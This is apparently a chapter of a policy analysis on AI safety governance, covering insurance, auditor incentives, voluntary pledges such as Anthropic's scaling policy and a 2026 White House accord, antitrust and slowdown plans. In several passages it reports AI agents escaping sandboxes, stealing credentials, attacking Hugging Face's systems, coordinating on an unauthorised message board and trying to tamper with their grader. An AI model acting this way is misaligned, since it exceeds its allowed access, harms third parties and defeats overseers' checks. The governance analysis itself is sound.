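Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts, such as inspections, safety conditions and prices that reflect risk, outweigh this effect, which economists call moral hazard. This can happen when the firm's choices were already distorted. In frontier AI, the distortions include a race for market share, overconfident founders, and companies that could not pay for the worst damage they might cause.

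Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. An insurer that had to pay for the whole disaster would have a reason to insist that the company spend up to $1 billion a year.

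Trout therefore thinks insurers could do the most good on catastrophes that harm people outside the transaction, because customers and lawsuits discipline companies least there. But insurance policies typically exclude these losses, and those that include them cap the payout. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times, while insurers put the biggest AI companies' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that cover on the scale the largest companies want does not exist. An insurer with a $50 million limit would expect to lose $50,000 a year on the disaster above, which would not pay for one full-time inspector.

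Insurers have good reasons for this caution. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) points out that many businesses depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $10 million in a typical year and hardly ever more than $20 million. If they all come from a fault in one shared model, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average yearly cost is the same, but the second insurer needs about fifty times the reserves. AI insurers also have no claims history to learn from, whereas the anaesthetists' insurers had years of injury claims.

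Trout doesn't expect the market to solve this, and prefers a narrow law requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophe through a specialised insurer, which they might own jointly. The law would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owned, because the same company would then be on both sides of the policy. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from a larger insurance market but did not fund the work. Akerlof warned that private institutions that solve the lemons problem tend to concentrate power, and a single insurer able to refuse cover to any AI developer would have a great deal of power.

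### Ratings of paperwork, and certificates for sale

Documents are the easiest things for an outsider to check. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests that insurers ask businesses with autonomous agents, among other things, whether each system has a named person responsible for it, a written policy on what it must not do, and controls that limit what it can reach. A careless company can write the policy and name the person in an afternoon. If it can do so as easily as a careful one, h − l is zero and the rating doesn't reward anyone for taking care. The controls are more informative, provided somebody tests them by trying to get past them.

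The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted Mondaq's advice, shows the difference between a written rule and an outside test. OpenAI had told an agent to test its own hacking abilities, and the agent found a way out of its sandbox and stole login details. A written rule against this would not have fixed the weakness in the sandbox, but an outside team that attacked the sandbox first might have found it. Trout lists similar failures in older insurance markets, where some insurers cut prices to win customers and some helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

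Who pays the tester matters as much as what the tester examines. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

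A company that wants an AI certificate usually chooses and pays its certifier, so the certifier has the same temptation to please its client, and no regulator oversees most certificates. Large customers and insurers could copy the Gujarat design without a law by paying into a fund that picks the tester, requiring vendors to submit the version they sell, and retesting a sample without notice.

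## Use pledges between competitors, and check that they are kept

A certificate can reward a careful company, but it can't stop a rival from releasing three months earlier. Competitors sometimes try to remove that danger by publicly promising to take the same precaution. No law punishes a firm just for breaking such a pledge, so the firm needs some other reason to keep it. American chemical companies and carmakers have both made such pledges, and the carmakers have a much better record of keeping them.

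### Chemical plants and car brakes

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged public trust in the whole chemical industry. In 1988 the main American association of chemical makers adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Every member had to accept the programme's principles and its codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. Members reported their own progress on the codes, and in the early years the programme did not require outsiders to check the reports.

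Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law makes factories report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, so King and Lenox could compare members with other chemical firms. Members improved no faster than the other firms, and by some estimates they improved more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later compared similar plants inside and outside the programme, and estimated that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent. A likely reason is that every member benefited from the programme's reputation, whether or not it had spent anything on cleaner plants.

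The same two researchers found that membership cut accidents at chemical plants by more than half. An accident damages the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The programme seems to have worked where members already had a reason to act and needed only organisation and advice.

In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022. The system uses a camera or radar to detect a vehicle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. The carmakers made the promise to the federal road-safety regulator and to IIHS, the insurers' institute that runs crash tests. In December 2023, IIHS announced that all 20 had kept it, which meant fitting the system to at least 95 percent of the light vehicles they built in the year from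 September 2022.

| | Responsible Care | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Open-ended, since a plant can always be cleaner | The price of a part that carmakers already sold as an option |
| What counted as success | Members' own reports on their management | The share of vehicles with a system that passes a set test |
| Threat of law | A general fear of tighter rules after Bhopal | A petition from safety groups for a rule on the same device |
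| Gain to the single firm | A reputation it shared with every member | Better crash ratings for its own cars |

The braking pledge differed from Responsible Care on all four counts, so two cases can't show which difference mattered most. We also can't tell how much the pledge sped up adoption, because nearly every carmaker signed, which left too few outsiders for comparison, and many companies were already fitting the system to more models each year.

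The carmakers had also promised something fairly easy. Their systems had to slow the car in tests at 12 and 25 miles an hour, but did not have to detect pedestrians. In 2024 the regulator issued a rule that requires much better performance, including at higher speeds and with pedestrians in the dark. This is more expensive to achieve, and the carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court.

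### How quickly cheating has to come to light

The two rival AI firms in the earlier example would each earn 4 if both tested their models and 3 if neither did. A firm that skipped the tests while its rival kept its promise to test would earn 7. In a single round both skip the tests, but real companies release one model after another, and a company that breaks its promise can lose its rival's cooperation later.

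Suppose that each firm values every release at a fraction w of the one before it. If one firm secretly stops testing, it earns 7 from each release until its rival finds out, n releases later. Both then stop testing for good and earn 3. Keeping the promise pays when

4 ≥ 7(1 − wⁿ) + 3wⁿ

which simplifies to wⁿ ≥ ¾.

| Value of the next release, compared with this one | Longest that cheating can stay hidden before it pays |
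|---|---|
| 95% | 5 releases |
| 90% | 2 releases |
| 80% | 1 release |
| 70% | Cheating always pays |

A pledge therefore lasts longer if someone discovers cheating quickly. But in the last row, even a perfect check can't sustain the pledge, because the firm cares too little about later releases. An AI company that believes the next model will decide the race is in this position. The check also has to be accurate, because a false accusation would end cooperation just as a true one would.

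### Anthropic's if-then promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes it as the first such framework from an AI company. Anthropic made the promise alone, but hoped that competitors would copy it and that such policies would become an industry standard or a basis for law.

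Under the policy, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards whenever a model passed a certain threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 the next stage. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what those models would need.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, so Anthropic would have to wait if the safeguards were not ready. Such a promise is easy to make because it requires nothing until a model reaches the threshold. But the company then has to keep it when its most valuable model is ready and its rivals are close behind.

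Part of the plan worked. In a post on the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build classifiers that block requests about weapons. The computation these classifiers need later fell by more than 90%. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. Governments have since based laws on these frameworks.

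An international pledge helped frameworks of this kind spread. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish them, according to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*. The signatories included Zhipu from China and a research institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but nobody can know whether it would give up a finished model until it has to decide.

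Anthropic's record shows how a company can loosen precise rules after falling short of them. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) listed its lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one set had not been designed to show the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that none of this had added much risk, and it deserves credit for looking for breaches and publishing them. It then extended the limit to six months and replaced the numerical margin with a general requirement.

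Anthropic made a larger change in May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic explained that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. This may be right, but a company isn't tightly bound by a standard it can rewrite in the month it has to meet it.

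### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required at ASL-3 | Anthropic keeps them, whatever rivals do |
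| Protecting models from theft by states | Required at a later level | A recommendation to the industry |
| Pausing | Anthropic waits if its safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic promises to delay only in two special cases |
| Reporting | Reports on each model | Adds a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of goals |

Anthropic had already built the safeguards in the first row, at what it calls reasonable cost. The one in the second row is far more demanding. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the security of AI models on a five-level scale. Williams and Freund describe the fourth level as protection against theft by state-level attackers, and RAND's own report describes the fifth as not currently possible. So Anthropic kept its promise where the measure had proved affordable and withdrew it where the measure was expensive or nobody knew how to do it, much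 as the carmakers had accepted the easy braking standard and opposed the hard one.

Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company had also expected its thresholds to act as alarms that would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but the alarms turned out to be unclear. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials finish after more powerful models have replaced the ones under study. Anthropic also complains that American politics meanwhile moved towards competitiveness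 and growth.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Designers of pledges should take this seriously, because a heavy penalty for finding danger discourages a company from finding any when the company itself does the testing and applies the rule.

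The weakness in the main argument is that every developer can use it. Anthropic says it can't stop because others won't, and the others can say the same about Anthropic. The argument correctly describes a collective action problem, but it also means that a change by one company gives the rest an excuse.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version. Their criticisms include these:

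- The change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models whose risks are unacceptable. An actual pause would have alarmed the public, and a report that calls the risk too high but defends the release will not.
- Many people had believed the promise was binding, Anthropic had not corrected them, and some now trust its other promises less.
- Companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may weaken them without adding any new transparency.
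- If only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has.
- Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

On reflection they became more favourable to the update. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy, because by its second version a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They therefore think it better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They also value the risk reports, which cover models used only inside the company and explain why it decided to go ahead. They think that whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

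Their argument is persuasive about honesty, but less so about what the public lost. Although the earlier promise had an escape clause, Anthropic would have had to invoke it publicly and defend doing so. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead without breaking any promise. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul pledge, which includes a clause about not developing a model at all. It can argue that version 3.0 is consistent with the pledge because each company sets its own thresholds, but the pledge doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether that is true.

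### The starting point of a conditional promise

Version 3.0 still contains promises to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else, it will hold back a highly capable model until it has made a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have made such a case, it will hold its model back until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If a single competitor has found a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay.

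Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's starting position has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do more. Both policies promise to match competitors, but they lead to different results when companies can't see clearly what the others are doing. Two such companies following the old policy would both keep strong safeguards, because neither has proof that the other has lowered its own. Under the new policy, both would stay at the weaker level for lack of proof that the other has done more.

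Anthropic accepts that it often won't have enough information to know whether the conditions of its promise apply. An auditor who could tell each company what the others are doing, without revealing their secrets, would make the promise much more useful. Conditional promises are easier to make than unconditional ones, and companies might agree to more of them if someone could supply this evidence.

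By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes:

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | States that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too, and rewords the threshold for AI that automates AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
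| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction, limits the complete reports to a group of at least 200 employees, and revises the research threshold again |

The trust's new powers and the duty to disclose redactions make the policy easier to check. But fewer people will see the full report, which makes checking harder because staff who can compare it with the public version are among the few people able to notice a misleading cut. Most of the company's staff will still see a version with minimal redactions. In April Anthropic also reported that it had met two roadmap goals by starting research projects on unusually strong security and completing a report on data retention. Outsiders can confirm that a project exists more easily than they can judge its quality.

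The research threshold is the least settled part. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. By July it meant either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress that was probably due to AI. Anthropic would not count the second condition as met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. Outsiders can't hold a company to a threshold that it has changed twice in five months, even though there are reasonable arguments for each wording and the company admits that the idea has been hard to define.

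### What the 2023 promises achieved

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and eight more joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The companies agreed, among other things, to test products internally and externally before release, protect them from hackers and insiders, label AI-made content, and share information about risks (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16.

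In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Average of the 16 companies | Just over 50% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |
| Companies scoring zero for protecting model weights | 11 of 16 |

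Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The low score for protecting them, including the zeros, is better evidence that companies disclose little than that their security is weak. The study measured disclosure, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. They also have a strong private reason to protect the weights, which may be the most valuable thing they own.

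But a company that keeps its pledge in secret gets no more credit than one that breaks it, and its rivals can't rely on it. An outside inspector could confirm that a company's defences meet a standard without publishing how they work. The average score also partly reflects who signed, because it includes companies such as Adobe and Palantir, which have much less to disclose about frontier models than OpenAI does. The pledges left so much open that the researchers had to write their own standard for judging them, two years after the companies signed.

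### The White House accord of 2026

The next pledge at the White House followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company undertakes to:

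1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
2. give an internal team the job of making sure that those controls work;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

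The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

The four undertakings resemble large companies' accounting checks, in which managers run the controls and others test them. The outside check is the most useful part, because companies can ignore internal warnings. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The accord may require little new from some signatories, though. Anthropic's policy already provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company has followed its procedures.

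The accord has no legal force and no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord doesn't define who counts as independent, what an auditor must test, or what a board must do about a serious problem. Nobody has to publish the results. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor and keep the report to itself. Factory auditors in Gujarat understated pollution under a similar arrangement.

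The accord originally had no deadlines either. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*).

| Agreed step | Due by |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
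| Minimum company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent board members to review compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

These dates are an improvement, because in January anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, in the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could hire one on time and still have no finished audit a year later.

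Coverage is also limited. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 promises but are not among the six signatories, and no Chinese developer signed either. This gap would matter more for a promise to hold back dangerous abilities, because a determined user could find them elsewhere. The controls would make each signatory's own models safer whoever else signs.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that some commentators have doubted how strict and clear the controls are. The first useful evidence will be what the auditors are allowed to examine, and whether any of them reports a failure.

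### When a safety pledge looks like a cartel

Competition law limits what rivals can promise each other. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Firms can face criminal charges for the worst kinds of agreement, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. An agreement to delay products is legally risky because cartels also keep products off the market.

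A good motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court rejected this because the law doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is bad for the public. An AI company would be making a similar argument if it defended a joint delay by saying that competition makes AI dangerous.

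Agreements about safety technology can also reduce safety. In 1969, American carmakers were accused of agreeing not to compete on pollution controls. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The three companies could clean the exhaust better than the law required, but they let each other know that they would not compete to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. A common safety standard can do the same harm if it leads each company to believe that it need not do better.

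| What competitors might agree on | Competition risk |
|---|---|
| Asking the government for a law | Very low, because American law protects joint petitions |
| Sharing test methods and reports of accidents | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Following a minimum safety standard | Moderate, and higher if it shuts out smaller firms |
| Delaying releases or limiting how capable models become | High |

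Proposals for companies to agree to slow AI development fall in the last row, though they aren't illegal in every form. A company can lawfully decide alone to wait, and can announce the conditions under which it would. Anthropic's conditional promises are of this kind and involve no agreement with other companies. But if several companies negotiated matching conditions in private, a court might conclude that they had made an agreement.

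To lower their antitrust risk, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement before they sign it. The department will state whether it intends to challenge the agreement, but that statement doesn't bind private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act offers more protection because it gives firms a defence against antitrust suits over voluntary agreements they make under government supervision. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let competing medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Without a legal basis of this kind, the participation of government officials is not enough to protect firms from antitrust suits.

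That matters for the regular meetings under the accord. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, attended on 3 December. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. Baker Botts reports that he has warned against companies using safety to win rules that protect them from competitors. Six large firms that write a standard together should publish it, invite smaller developers to comment, and leave every company free to exceed it.

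### Making a promise enforceable after all

A company that breaks a pledge may have deceived its customers, and the FTC can act against deceptive business practices. It asks whether the company made a claim, whether the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers, and whether it was material, meaning it could affect what they buy or do.

Online privacy became partly enforceable this way. In the 1990s, most American websites had no general legal duty to publish a privacy policy, but once they published one, the FTC could treat a broken promise as deception. In 2014 Snapchat settled charges that it had misled users by telling them their messages would disappear. Facebook settled similar privacy charges and accepted an order in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. The method can be slow, since Facebook's large penalty came only after the second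 case.

The same reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose a company tells business customers that an independent auditor has tested every model it sells, but it has released two that nobody tested. The claim is specific and false, and it would matter to a hospital choosing a supplier. The FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to involve compulsory testimony and documents. No broken safety pledge had led to a penalty by early December 2026, so it is still uncertain how well this would work.

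How easily a broken pledge can be proven depends largely on its wording. A promise to hire an auditor by 31 December has clearly been kept or broken by 1 January. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to have "robust" controls, and nearly impossible if it promised only to "aim" for something. Anthropic describes the goals on its roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", which would make a deception case over a missed goal difficult. A company can also change its policy openly, as Anthropic did, and then it has not deceived anyone about its plans.

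Enforcement can make promises vaguer, because a company can be penalised for breaking a clear promise but not a vague one. Large customers can counter this by writing the pledge into their contracts. A bank's contract could require its AI supplier to name its auditor and provide the audit report within 30 days, and let the bank leave without a fee if the supplier doesn't. The supplier then has a reason to be precise, because it would otherwise lose the sale, and the bank doesn't need to wait for a regulator. Such contracts protect the customer rather than the public, so they suit controls on leaks or unauthorised actions better than safeguards against weapons development.

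### A checklist for a pledge

Anyone can ask these questions about a pledge before relying on it. The braking pledge does well on most of them. The answers for the accord are as of early December 2026.

| Question | Automatic braking | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone prove that a company has broken it? | Yes, by counting vehicles | Yes for hiring an auditor, hardly for "robust" controls |
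| Does every step have a date? | Yes | No, the audits have no end date |
| Who sets the test? | IIHS and the regulator | Nobody yet |
| Who chooses and pays the checker? | The companies supplied the production figures, but others set the test | Each company can hire its own |
| Can the public see results for each company? | Yes | The accord doesn't require it |
| How much of the activity does it cover? | More than 99 percent of the market | Six companies, none of them Chinese |
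| What does breaking it cost? | A worse crash rating, and a stronger case for a mandatory rule | Embarrassment, and perhaps a later law |
| Who can change the terms? | No carmaker could change the target alone | The accord sets no procedure |
| Does it limit products or prices? | No | No, unless the shared standards shut out rivals |

To repair the auditing promise, the signatories could agree that by 30 April 2027 a tester will have spent four weeks trying to make each company's newest agent break out of its test environment. The tester would come from a list kept by the task force and be paid from a common fund. Within 30 days the tester would publish the number of attempts and successes and whether the company had fixed the weaknesses, but not the methods. Any company could still exceed the standard or release its models when it liked, which keeps the competition risk low. A company that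 missed the date would appear on the published list with a blank beside its name.

If the test cost, say, $2 million per company, that would be very little compared with what these firms spend on computing, and the test would help a careful company sell to cautious customers. If companies still refused to sign, the reason would probably be fear of what the tester might find or of what a rival might do during the delay, not the price. A better-written pledge can't remove either fear.

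## Decide whether the proposal needs force, and how much

American carmakers have had to fit seat belts in new cars since 1968, but in the early 1980s only a small minority of drivers wore them. A lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by about 45 percent, according to the federal road-safety regulator. Fastening it took a few seconds and protected the wearer whatever other drivers did. Judged by most of the five questions, belt use should have spread without help.

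A rough calculation shows why few drivers wore seat belts voluntarily. Suppose unbelted drivers die at a rate of one per 50 million miles. On a ten-mile trip the risk is 1 in 5 million, and a belt removes 45 percent of it, so drivers have to buckle up about 11 million times to save one life. At five seconds each time, that is 21 months of buckling to save perhaps forty years of life. The belt is well worth the time, but drivers can't see this from any single trip, because they almost always get home without it.

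The regulator tried strong force early. Most new cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had buckled up, and drivers hated this so much that Congress banned any such requirement the same year. Fines for not wearing a belt worked better. New York's belt law, the first in the country, took effect in December 1984, and nearly every other state followed. Use jumped when a law began, then often slipped back once drivers noticed the police wrote few tickets. In 1993 North Carolina combined checkpoints with a publicity campaign called Click It or Ticket, and use climbed from about two-thirds of drivers to about four-fifths. About nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear a belt. New Hampshire, which has no belt law for adults, still has one of the lowest rates.

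So a cheap measure that protects the person who adopts it can still need a law, though a small fine was enough once people expected the police to enforce it. People have less reason to adopt safety measures that mainly protect strangers.

### Eight AI proposals

The table applies the five questions to eight proposals. The last column is a judgement.

| Proposal | How many must adopt it | Cost to the adopter | Gain the adopter keeps | Works while few adopt | Buyers can see it | Force it probably needs |
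|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block weapons requests | Every capable model, to stop a determined user | About 1% more computing, some wrong refusals | Fewer scandals | Partly | Hardly | Disclosure and outside tests |
| Sandboxes for coding agents | One company is enough | Engineering work | Fewer interruptions | Yes | Yes, in their own work | None |
| Watermarks on AI text | Nearly every tool | Users who prefer unmarked text | Almost none | Barely | Yes, and some dislike it | A legal duty on all large providers |
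| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | One company is enough to learn about that company | Staff time, risk to trade secrets | Some trust from buyers and recruits | Yes | Only if the findings are public | A legal duty to admit them |
| Security that can stop a state from stealing a model | Every company with a comparable model | Very high, and perhaps not yet possible | Protection of its own property | Partly | No | Law, and probably public money |
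| A wait before a new model helps build the next | All close rivals | Slower research | Little | Barely | No | Law, with inspectors |
| A limit on how capable models may become | All frontier developers | Its best future products | Little | Barely | Partly | A licence |
| A ban on superintelligence | Everyone, in every country | The largest profits it hopes for | A small share in avoiding disaster | No | Partly | Prohibition and treaties |

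A proposal can move to a different row as its cost changes. When classifiers added 24 percent to the computing bill, developers had a fair excuse for leaving them out. At 1 percent that excuse is mostly gone, and a legal minimum would upset few of the companies that already use classifiers. But a law on classifiers would still leave a gap, because a classifier that runs on a company's servers has no effect on models that people download.

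### Why companies rarely slow down alone

The last three proposals in the table have the same weakness. The adopter bears the burden immediately, gains little by acting alone, and loses customers and staff to competitors that refuse.

Suppose five AI companies each have an independent 2 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. If one company stops, the figure falls to 7.8 percent, so the company has given up its whole business to reduce everybody's risk by less than two percentage points. If its customers and researchers then move to the other four, and this raises each one's risk to 2.4 percent, the total is 9.3 percent, almost as high as before the company stopped.

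A waiting period sets a company back much less than stopping does, but the setback grows as AI gets better at research. Suppose the newest model lets a company do research s times as fast as the previous one did. If the company waits W days before using the new model, the work it does in that time would have taken W/s days with the new model. The company therefore loses W(1 − 1/s) days by waiting.

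| Research speed with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 8 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 30 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 60 days |

The companies could easily keep the promise in the first row. In the last row, where AI is improving itself quickly and the wait matters most, a company that keeps the promise falls two months behind a rival that doesn't, and this happens again with every new model.

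Companies sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Earlier that year, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote that the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

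The real cost is hard for outsiders to judge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the six-week delay made headlines and that its products kept shipping on schedule. Index funds were also due to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought. Still, these delays lasted weeks or a few months, and the company could end each one whenever it chose.

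### What the slowdown plans ask for

Four plans from late 2026 try to remove the penalty for going first. They differ most in who would enforce them.

| Plan | What it asks | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Outside evaluators in each company, common limits among democracies, then coordination with China and others | Companies and evaluators at first, then governments |
| Amodei, November | Five legal duties, including a waiting period | A federal agency that could block a model |
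| OpenAI, November | No model beyond an agreed level of capability until its safeguards are good enough | Not specified |
| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, September | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until rules exist | A new cabinet department |

### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement), and safety work could not keep up. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment in July, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Amodei fears that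 within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers had little to study. He now expects that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. This is a better argument for slowing down than most, because it specifies what the time is for. Outsiders can also judge each delay by asking what the companies learned during it.

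Anthropic promised to admit evaluators immediately, without waiting for rivals. The arrangement is modeled on banking, where government supervisors work inside large banks. The other steps need governments, partly because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on limits among themselves.

By late November, eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed no new law, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, points out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei therefore outlined a bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), written from opposite political sides, describe its five parts in similar terms:

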